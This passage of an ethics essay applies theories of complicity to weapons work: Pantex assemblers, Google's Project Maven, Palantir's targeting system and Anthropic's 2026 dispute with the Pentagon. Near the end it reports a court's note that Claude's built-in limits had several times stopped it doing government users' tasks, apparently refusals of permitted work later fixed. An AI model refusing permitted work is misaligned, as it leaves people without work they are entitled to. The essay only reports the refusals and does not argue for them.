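Oderberg asks how necessary the help is in practice. He imagines someone who gives a password to a fraudster. If nobody else knows the password, the helper is deeply implicated and needs a serious reason. If the fraudster could easily get it another way, a lesser reason is enough. But someone who hands it over without a reason still does wrong, even if ten other people would have done the same.

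A consequentialist may ask why helping with the fraud needs any justification if it will happen anyway. Oderberg answers that the helper still takes part in this fraud, whatever might have happened in a different one. The side effects Grisez describes give an answer that a consequentialist could also accept, because even an easily replaced helper can cause them.

How replaceable someone is makes no difference once the help is formal or, for Oderberg, immediate. *Butterflies and Wheels* describes some young men who come across an old man on his own, and one of them is determined that somebody should rob him. If another of them robs the old man, nobody would call the robber blameless because the first would have done it otherwise. Replacement could excuse the robber only if it also excused the hit man.

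Much therefore depends on what George would have to do in the laboratory. A chemist who properly does the job of making a poison more effective aims at a more effective poison, even if he hates the idea of anyone using it. Success in the research is part of his plan for earning a salary, just as the escort service's work was part of the plan of Christine, the agency manager who abhorred prostitution. If developing such weapons is wrong, he is doing the wrong himself, and neither his children's distress nor the rival's zeal can justify it. Nor can the 20 units he would save, which put him in much the same position as the adviser who tells a criminal to shoot only at the legs.

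The judgment could be different if George kept the laboratory's accounts or looked after its heating. His cooperation would then normally be material, and his family's need and the ease of replacing him would count for a good deal. It would be harder to classify his cooperation if he took the research post and deliberately worked slowly. He wouldn't want the weapon to succeed, but he couldn't keep the job without producing something the laboratory could use, and he would have to lie about holding back.

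### The two sides of the river

Rabbis were arguing about replaceable helpers many centuries before Liguori. The Talmud's *Avodah Zarah*, a tractate on dealings with idolaters, opens with a ruling that forbids Jews to do business with them in the three days before their festivals. Sefaria's *Lifnei Iver* explains two possible reasons that the rabbis discussed. One is that the idolater will thank his god for the deal. The other is that he will sacrifice the animal he buys, so the seller breaks the command in Leviticus 19:14 not to put a stumbling block before the blind, which the rabbis read as a ban on enabling another person to sin. The second reason does not apply if the idolater already has suitable animals of his own, though the first still does.

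The discussion on page 6b tests this with a nazirite, a person who has vowed not to drink wine. Weinbach (2003), in *Avoda Zara 2-8*, explains that another Jew may not hand him a cup, even of his own wine. The ban from Leviticus applies when the wine is across a river and he can't reach it without help. If he and the wine are on the same side, he could have picked it up himself, and whoever hands it to him has not broken that command. My Jewish Learning's *Avodah Zarah 6* (2025) describes the stumbling block as enabling a sin that would not otherwise have taken place, which is close to the test a consequentialist would use. The rabbis never settled whether the stumbling block was the reason for the festival ruling, but the ruling stands either way.

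In George's case the laboratory can't do the work alone but can find another chemist. Later authorities disagreed about this kind of situation when discussing loans at interest, which Jewish law forbids between Jews. Borrower and lender each enable the other's sin. Din Online (2014) reports that the *Penei Moshe*, a rabbinic work, clears the borrower of enabling the lender's sin if the lender could have lent to somebody else at the same rate. The *Mishneh LaMelekh*, a commentary on Maimonides' law code, disagrees. It counts the sinner as being on the same side of the river only if he could manage alone or with a non-Jew's help. If he needs a Jew, it is no excuse that another Jew would have helped.

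That is a good answer to the replacement argument. The other Jew would be breaking the same command, so the sin can't happen unless somebody breaks it, and no one may justify his own breach by predicting another person's. A non-Jewish substitute is different because this ban on helping doesn't bind him in the same way. By analogy, the rival's availability excuses George only if the rival would do nothing wrong by taking the job. The older chemist plainly thinks the rival's work would be worse than George's.

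Help that the biblical ban does not cover may still break a rabbinic one. Weinbach writes that the Sages forbade abetting a sinner even when he could sin without help. Halacha2Go's *Laws of Lifnei Iver* more cautiously attributes this view to many of the early authorities. On that view the rabbis, like the Catholic writers, considered replaceable help less serious than necessary help but still objected to it. The rabbinic ban, however, is a rule and does not require the helper to weigh his reasons.

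The table sets out the answers for George, taking him to be a research chemist and supposing that the research is wrong.

| Approach | What the keener rival changes | Should George accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple replacement argument | Decides the matter | Yes, if replacement is more than about 83 per cent likely |
| Glover | Matters, along with side effects and other uses of George's time | Often no, but yes if these are too weak |
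| MacAskill | Can justify a harmful career for someone who donates | No, if Williams is right about his commitments |
| Williams | Improves the outcome but doesn't settle what George should do | No |
| Catholic writers | Lowers the reason needed for material help only | No, if he must aim at a working weapon |
| Talmudic rule, by analogy | May lift the biblical ban, though authorities disagree | No, where the rabbinic ban on assisting applies |

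## Workers at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, 1981 to 1983

In August 1981, about 2,400 workers in Texas faced a choice similar to the one Williams imagined for George. They worked at Pantex, a government plant 17 miles north-east of Amarillo that did the final assembly of every American nuclear weapon. Leroy Matthiesen, the Catholic bishop of Amarillo, asked them to think about what they were doing and to look for other jobs.

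Matthiesen was pastor of the parish around the plant from 1971 to 1980. In his 2010 essay for U.S. Catholic, *Let's drop the bomb*, he recalled that he used to reassure parishioners who had qualms about working there and refer them to the bishop. In May 1980 he became the bishop. That summer a nun challenged him to condemn the plant, and the diocesan council of priests backed her. The next year a deacon who worked at Pantex and his wife asked him whether the job was morally acceptable. That August the Reagan administration approved production of the neutron bomb, which Pantex was going to assemble. The warhead kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings.

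### The appeal and the response

The Texas Observer's *Amarillo Bishop Says 'Resign'* (1981) printed Matthiesen's statement in full. Most of it argues against the arms race, but in one sentence Matthiesen urges people who help to make or store nuclear bombs to think about their work, "to resign from such activities", and to find peaceful jobs. Some later quotations have "neutron bombs" in place of nuclear bombs, which would limit the appeal to one new weapon, but Matthiesen remembered it as covering nuclear weapons in general. He had written the statement in case reporters asked for his views, and an editor at the diocesan newspaper leaked it. He believed he was the first American bishop to raise the issue with bomb workers.

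He went further in The Texas Observer. If Amarillo had an abortion clinic, he said, he would feel bound to tell a Catholic employee that he could not work there and consider himself a practising Catholic. "What's the difference? Both are taking life," he said. But he saw "some validity" in Reagan's claim that the neutron bomb would deter an attack.

The comparison with a clinic is the weakest part of his case. Catholics who oppose abortion think an abortion clinic does wrong every day it operates. Pantex produced weapons that might never kill anyone, so the comparison works only if making them, or threatening people with them, is wrong even if they are never used. The comparison also treats all clinic workers alike, though a surgeon and a receptionist have very different connections to the abortions.

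The bishops of Texas unanimously supported Matthiesen, but most of his neighbours did not. According to *Cold War Anxieties, Patriotism, and Religious Antinuclearism in the Texas Panhandle*, the plant's workers were proud of their jobs and relied on the pay, and some people accused the bishop of being a Russian spy. Only one worker resigned, and some accounts say nobody did. Far more software engineers left Google in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.

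Matthiesen also created a Solidarity Peace Fund to help workers who wanted to leave, and Catholic Family Services offered them job counselling. Many Pantex employees responded by cancelling their gifts to the United Way, which raised money for several local charities, including Catholic Family Services. The Battalion's *Charity continues job counseling* (1982) reported that Catholic Family Services returned a $10,000 donation from the bishop to calm the dispute, even though none of the United Way's money paid for the counselling. It went on counselling Pantex workers as it would anyone else, and several had phoned to ask about other jobs.

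### The bishops' letter of 1983

Some people credited the Texas bishops with prompting the national conference of bishops to set up a committee on nuclear weapons in November 1981. Its five members included Thomas Gumbleton, who was active in the Catholic peace movement, and John O'Connor, who, according to The Catholic Register, had been the navy's chief of chaplains. By Matthiesen's account, a majority of the bishops first voted to condemn nuclear weapons altogether at their meeting in Chicago in May 1983, but the next day they accepted the weapons as a temporary deterrent, many of them reluctantly, to follow the Vatican. According to Fahey's *Bishop Thomas Gumbleton and Pax Christi USA's Contribution* (2022), they approved the finished letter by 238 votes to 9.

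In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the National Conference of Catholic Bishops condemned any use of nuclear weapons against cities, even in retaliation, and could see no situation that would justify using them first. They accepted keeping nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but only as a step towards disarmament. They rejected the pursuit of nuclear superiority and any plan to fight and win a nuclear war.

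The US Catholic bishops gave defence workers one paragraph in their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. They did not "presume or pretend that clear answers exist" to the choices these workers faced, and they expected different people to reach different judgments. They wrote that those who decided in conscience to leave should find support in the Catholic community, and that those who stayed, or who made a profit from weapons, should find guidance and support "for the ongoing evaluation of their work".

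The bishops supported both workers who left and workers who stayed, but they expected those who stayed to keep asking whether they should. This position was far milder than Matthiesen's call to resign. The bishops were much stricter with soldiers, who they said could not rightly carry out orders aimed at killing non-combatants. The theory of cooperation explains the difference, since a soldier who fires at a city does the wrong himself, whereas a worker contributes to an act that someone else may or may not carry out.

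### What the wrong is

A Pantex worker had to decide what wrong he was helping with before he could ask how close he was to it, whereas a servant who helps his master climb through a window at night already knows what the wrong is.

The most obvious wrong would be an attack on a city. Nobody had decided to launch one, and supporters of deterrence said that the point of having the weapons was to avoid ever using them. On this view, the worker was contributing to a risk and might never help anyone do wrong.

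But the threat may be wrong even if nobody carries it out. In Catholic teaching, someone who seriously intends to kill innocent people does wrong even if the occasion never arises, and the bishops held that deterrence may not rest on such an intention. It was hard to tell whether American deterrence rested on one. Officials assured the bishops that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such, but its war plan identified 60 military targets inside Moscow, and the officials admitted that they were prepared to retaliate massively. The bishops thought that such strikes could be disproportionate even if nobody aimed at civilians. An assembler in Texas, unlike the bishops' committee, had no way to question officials about this.

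Matthiesen thought that making the weapons was also wrong, and in 2010 he was still asking the bishops to condemn their production and assembly unconditionally. Most of his colleagues had not done so in 1983. They accepted that a country may keep such weapons for a time, which would have been hard to reconcile with the view that everyone who builds them does wrong.

### An assembler, a designer and a cook

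If assembling nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, the assembler commits the wrong himself and no reason can excuse him. If the wrong is threatening to use them, his help is close, because the threat depends on working warheads and he completes them. If the wrong is an attack on a city, his help is more remote, since other people would still have to deploy the weapon, order its use and launch it. He need not intend an attack, because he gets his wages whether or not one happens.

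A worker's reason for doing the job may matter more than he expects. "It's our job; it's our livelihood," the president of one of the plant's unions told The Texas Observer (1986). At a public meeting in 2000, by contrast, one worker was proud of having helped keep the peace through deterrence. On Grisez's account, people intend the means by which their plans are supposed to succeed, so an assembler who builds warheads to make the threat work intends the threat. If the government means to carry out that threat against civilians, he comes close to formal cooperation, while a colleague who thinks only about his pay may be cooperating materially. It is odd that caring about peace should put a worker in a worse position. He can avoid the problem if he supports deterrence within the limits the bishops set, but he would have to know those limits and whether the government kept to them.

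A weapon designer can't say that he only assembles what other people planned, because he decides what the weapon will do. The neutron bomb was meant to answer a Soviet tank attack in Europe, and the National Conference of Catholic Bishops thought it unjustifiable to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack. A designer who worked out how much radiation would stop a tank's crew would be planning for that use. He could reply that the bomb was meant to deter the attack. He could also point out that the bishops did not regard their specific judgments as binding in conscience, and gave their opposition to first use as an example. Improving the locks that prevent an unauthorized launch would be much easier to defend, since the bishops asked for better control over the weapons.

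Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, reaches a similar view without using the Catholic terms. He argues that engineers have a "second order responsibility", like that of an accessory to a crime, for the employers they choose and the kinds of arms they develop. He does not blame someone who designs a normal weapon that someone else later uses against civilians. That excuse is weaker for the designer of a nuclear warhead, who can foresee that even a strike on a military target might kill huge numbers of civilians.

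The canteen cook makes the same lunch he would make in a school. The plant could easily replace him, or the workers could bring sandwiches. His help is material and remote, and an ordinary wage is enough to justify it. Grisez would still ask whether years at the plant had made the cook stop caring what it produced. The cook has reason to think about that from time to time, but it is hardly a reason to resign.

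### A family's livelihood

A worker who resigned from Pantex might have had to move his family or accept much lower pay. Holley (1982), in *How Much Is Enough?*, described the plant as the largest industrial employer in the Texas Panhandle, at a time when national unemployment was 9.8 per cent and two other plants in the area were about to close. Grisez recognizes that people whose work contributes to others' wrongs often need their jobs to support their families.

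The condemnation of 1679 seems to count against such workers, because the servant with the ladder was also afraid of losing his place, but at most it shows that keeping a job is too weak a reason for helping so closely with a rape. The servant's master was about to commit the crime, and nobody thought that the ladder made rape less likely, whereas many people thought that nuclear weapons made nuclear war less likely. The scale of the possible harm does count against the workers, because a nuclear attack could kill millions of people and a graver wrong needs a stronger reason.

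The need to support a family plainly justifies the cook's work at the plant. It probably justifies an assembler's work too, at least until he can find a comparable job, if deterrence is acceptable on the bishops' conditions. This reason weakens with time, because someone who has had five years to look for another job can no longer say he had no choice. If the government intends to kill civilians, it is hard to see how a salary could justify finishing the weapons. An assembler would probably not accept that excuse from a Soviet worker if the Soviet weapons were aimed at the assembler's children.

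A designer may have a weaker claim to need this particular job, because he is more likely to have skills that other employers want.

Matthiesen's fund mattered because a family's need is a weaker reason for the father to stay if a church supports them while he looks for other work. But the $10,000 the charity returned came to about four dollars for each worker at the plant, so it could have helped only a few families.

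### Did resigning make a difference?

The older chemist's prediction that somebody else would do the work was right about Pantex, as far as anyone can tell, since there is no sign that the plant had trouble finding workers. Two months before the appeal, the Texas Observer's *More Nuclear Bombs To Be Made at Pantex* (1981) reported that a $55 million expansion was already under way. The workforce rose from about 2,400 in 1981 to 2,500 a year later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Pantex weapon assembly operations*, a photograph caption from about 1985, puts it at 2,700, with production rising.

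A single resignation would have made little difference even if nobody had filled the post. Holley says that the plant assembled at least three weapons a day. At three a day, 2,500 workers would assemble 750 weapons in a year of 250 working days, or 0.3 per worker. If there was a 90 per cent chance that someone would replace a worker who left, resigning would reduce expected output by 0.03 of a weapon a year. Matthiesen wrote that the United States had 25,000 warheads and argued that more were pointless because each side could already destroy the other many times over. If so, one warhead fewer would prevent very little harm. A new kind of weapon could matter more if it made commanders more willing to use it. If deterrence works, a smaller arsenal might make war more likely, so a consequentialist can't be sure whether resigning would reduce the expected harm or increase it.

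This is weak evidence of what would have happened if several hundred assemblers had left together. Pantex was the only plant in the country that did this work, and one congressman thought the weapons programme could not risk a delay there. In 2015 the workers held the plant's first strike in forty years, but it was over health insurance.

Matthiesen's appeal influenced the church more than the plant. It helped start the process that led to the 1983 letter, and he had been moved to speak partly by the deacon who asked him about working at the plant. A worker who raises a question with someone influential may do more good than one who leaves quietly. Glover wanted consequentialists to count this kind of influence, though here it didn't depend on anyone resigning.

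According to Matthiesen, the bishops also agreed to review their position every five years and to move from accepting deterrence to condemning it once the Cold War ended. In 2010 he complained that they had never put the matter back on their agenda. Pantex still maintains the American nuclear stockpile.

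## Google and Project Maven, from 2018 to the Iran war

When a bishop in Texas asked weapons workers to think about leaving their jobs, almost none of them left. At Google in 2018, thousands of employees acted on their own initiative and signed a letter against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, and the company decided not to renew it. Unlike in George's story, we know what happened after the refusal. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, and eight years later it used the resulting system in the Iran war.

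### The contract and the letter

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. The aim, according to the founding memo quoted in The Washington Times (2018), was "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". Google supplied software that recognizes objects. Such software learns from labelled pictures what a truck or a person looks like from above, then marks likely trucks and people in new footage for an analyst to check.

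According to The Week's *Project Maven*, Google told its staff that the work was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes" and used only open-source software available to any of its cloud customers. A spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was intended to save lives. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* records that Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, also defended the deal to employees.

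In April 2018, nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. The number of signatures later passed 4,000, and some 400 outside academics and researchers backed the employees. About a dozen employees resigned over the project in May.

The employees had already responded to the replacement argument. Common Dreams (2018) quotes their reply that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make the work "any less risky for Google", given its history and its reach into people's lives. That addresses a worry about Google's reputation, but it doesn't show that refusing would prevent any harm. Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* reproduces a stronger line: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." Like the Catholic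 writers, the employees claimed that a helper is responsible for his help even when somebody else makes the final decision.

In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its Project Maven contract when it expired the next year. It also published AI principles, including a pledge not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

### Whether the work was "non-offensive"

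Google's term "non-offensive" could describe the work itself or only what Google hoped the Pentagon would do with it. Two engineers might write the same code for the same customer on the same terms, one hoping it will help drones hit their targets and the other hoping it will only protect soldiers and civilians. In that case, "non-offensive" describes only the second engineer's hopes.

The contract could have made the phrase true. Google could have barred the software's use on any video that strike teams used, or insisted on a right to check how the military used the results. In its defence, Google pointed out that the code was open source and that a human would look at the images, but neither fact limits what happens afterwards. An analyst who confirms that the software has identified a truck may then count it or recommend bombing it.

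The military was already using Maven in war zones when the staff wrote their letter. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven's models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Several contractors worked on the models, and the Pentagon has kept secret how many strikes the models assisted, so outsiders can't tell whether Google's software contributed to any.

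A strike in October 2019, the year Google's contract was due to expire, shows how close this kind of help can be to the harm. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria when Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying three men home from a day's work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

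The software only marked a vehicle, and marking vehicles is a morally neutral kind of act in Oderberg's sense. But the commander probably would not have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed, and his decision was almost the only step between the mark and the strike.

If Google sincerely did not want its software to help with wrongful attacks, it was not a formal cooperator in them. It could still have been a material cooperator, and its reason might not have been good enough. Calling the work non-offensive made both questions sound settled.

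The wording of the 2018 pledge was an improvement, because "directly facilitate" refers to what the help does, but the pledge was still hard to apply. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *When it comes to AI and weapons, the tech world needs philosophers*, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins pointed out that software for distinguishing people from objects might lead a drone operator to hold fire or might help the operator attack. He thought it was unclear whether Maven broke the new rule. If the work had been as harmless as Google said, the rule would not have stopped Google from renewing it.

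### Palantir's system

Palantir, a data company that already worked for the government, became Maven's main industry partner shortly after Google withdrew. Its role went beyond Google's, chiefly through the Maven Smart System, a single map-based interface that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how the system works. Vision software puts a yellow box around a possible target. A user selects it and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The system can also rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said this used to take eight or nine separate systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using the system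 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

This system cannot be called non-offensive, because it connects finding a target to attacking it. By May 2025 the limit on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion and the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS later estimated about 80,000. The system also came to include Anthropic's language model, Claude. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

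Meanwhile, in February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, and two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. This is a version of the replacement argument in which the more eager rivals are less democratic countries.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS says the Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths and later 156.

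The main cause is fairly well established. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the base. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry blamed the United States. The newspaper found that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, but the military was still using old targeting data. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

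Maven's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and notes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed site it already knew about. The Decoder, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's report that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators listed excessive reliance on Maven among the causes, along with bad intelligence and outdated images, according to a French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que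 l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026).

Most of these accounts could be true at once. If officers received warnings and went ahead anyway, Palantir can fairly blame them. But speed is a large part of what Palantir sells. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and although many people share that work, the pace makes it tempting to skip a check. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, written years before Minab, Schwarz argued that working at a machine's speed weakens people's ability to make moral decisions. CSIS thinks the system can speed up decisions without making them worse. That is possible if people spend some of the time saved on checking, but according to CNN they did not.

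Better object recognition, which Google worked on, would not obviously have saved the school, because the planners were wrong about who was using the building.

### Four people and the strike

How severely to judge the people who helped depends on what they helped with. If the American accounts are right that nobody meant to hit a school, the wrong at Minab was gross carelessness in choosing targets. Someone who thinks the whole war unjust would count every strike as a wrong and judge all the helpers more severely.

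The researcher who published the vision method is the most remote from the strike. Other people had to adapt the method, install it, choose a target and fire, and it also has many peaceful uses. Like a tradesman who sells ladders, the researcher supplied something useful that others could misuse, and the ordinary reasons for publishing research are enough to justify publishing the method.

The engineer who adapted the method for drones is much closer, because he knows the customer and has seen the footage. If his software marks a vehicle, an attack may need only an analyst's check and a commander's order. His help is material and proximate, so he needs a serious reason. Saving civilian lives would be one, if he had evidence that the software did so. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, suggested that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less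 than 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software has improved since, but an engineer who saw such figures at the time should have doubted that it would spare civilians unless people checked its work carefully.

His close connection to a strike in 2018 does not mean he was closely involved in the Minab strike. Others had rebuilt the system by then, and the error apparently came from old intelligence about a known site. The passage of time alone would not excuse him, but there is no sign that his work contributed.

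The manager who signed the contract is a step further from any strike than the engineer, but she decided that the company would help at all. She could also have demanded limits on use, which a single engineer could not. Counting causal steps, as Oderberg does, makes her look less involved than she is. Grisez's attention to side effects corrects this, because the manager's approval reassures the customer and may persuade engineers who had doubts. If the work is wrong, persuading them is what theologians call scandal, which means leading others into wrongdoing.

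The analyst is the closest to the wrong. If she confirms a building as a military target without checking the date of the intelligence, she is arguably committing the wrong herself, and a busy shift is no excuse. But people that close to a wrong can often prevent it. The analyst of 2019 had the same kind of job and used it to report that the site had changed.

Pope Leo XIV addressed people in such positions in *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical, a letter on Church teaching. He presented it at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the presentation that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence AI developers, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

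In paragraph 209 Leo warns that people who look only at their own sector may be cooperating without knowing it. This warning applies most to researchers and engineers. The tradesman with the ladders could plead ignorance, but that plea is weaker for someone who could easily have found out. A vision researcher can't trace every use of a published method, but after the protests of 2018 he would almost certainly have known that armies wanted it.

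In paragraph 199 Leo asks for an identifiable chain of responsibility that includes those who design a system as well as those who use it. The American military does not seem able to provide one. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a military spokesperson told reporters the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If so, an engineer cannot find out whether his software marked a car that the military then bombed. Suppliers could build the system to record which detections led to which strikes, and refuse to sell it without that record.

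An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues instead that private companies should not have to guard against the misuse of military AI, and that the Pentagon has abandoned practices meant to protect civilians. The Pentagon is more to blame than its suppliers for its own strikes, but in the Catholic method a principal's guilt does not reduce a helper's. When a customer drops its precautions, the supplier can more easily foresee the harm and needs a better reason to go on helping.

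### What the refusal changed

In paragraph 212, Leo answers people who think their choices cannot make a difference. The Maven case gives his answer some support, though less than he might want.

Google could have replaced any one of the dozen employees who resigned or of those who signed, but it could not easily replace or ignore 4,000 employees together. Within about two months it had decided to leave Project Maven. The older chemist's argument fails here because it is about one person refusing alone.

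The argument that someone else would have done the work is stronger for Google as a whole. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017, so the Pentagon had plenty of substitutes. Palantir arrived soon after Google left, and Maven was helping to pick targets in Syria the following year. Any delay was probably short, though no public account gives its length.

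In October 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Other bidders remained, so the Pentagon lost little. But the pledge applied to all of Google's AI and lasted more than six years.

A consequentialist also needs to know whether slowing Maven down would have been good. The best available figures come from Somalia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived there, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came with the extra strikes, and about 19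 came from a higher death rate per strike.

President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. That could explain both increases, so neither number shows what effect Maven had. Faster detection may have made more strikes possible, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced harm. This undermines Google's claim that Maven would save lives, but does not prove that the software caused deaths.

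Google might have reduced the expected harm by staying in Project Maven, since another supplier was almost certain to replace it and Palantir was keener to do the work. As in George's case, being even slightly more careful than the replacement would have been enough. But it is not clear that Google would have remained more careful for long, because its main restraint was its own staff, and it could only have stayed by overruling them. By 2026, Google had dropped its weapons pledge and agreed to supply its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

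## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon in 2026

The Google employees who protested in 2018 wanted their company to stay out of warfare altogether. Anthropic, whose language model Claude later became part of the Maven system, was willing to work for the Pentagon but wanted to rule out two uses of Claude. The Pentagon rejected those limits in February 2026, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

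### The two exclusions

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the resulting lawsuits in San Francisco, set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months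 of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every AI services contract.

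Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon shut the company out of its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

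The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments like the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours afterwards. By OpenAI's account, the agreement let the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own technical safeguards. Within days, after heavy criticism, OpenAI announced an added ban on intentionally using the system for domestic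 surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal in March.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to label Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticizing the administration's views on AI. She also noted that a Pentagon official called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on 2 March, then emailed Amodei a draft contract on 4 March and wrote "I think we are very close here."

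On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions about regulating AI. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

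For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Part of the judges' disagreement was about what Anthropic's restrictions could do. Katsas noted that the company trains some limits into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that this would happen again during an operation. Lin found that Claude had refused tasks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly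 to fix the problem. She also found that Anthropic cannot alter a model, shut it down or see what users type into it after delivering it to the Pentagon.

Lin's findings about what Anthropic could do to a model already in use are hard to dispute. Katsas's worry makes more sense for future models, because Anthropic trains each one. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it.

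### What the theologians argued

Fourteen scholars filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case on 16 March, under the name Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026). They disagreed about what good AI can do and where Anthropic and similar companies are taking it, but they agreed that Anthropic was right to refuse both uses.

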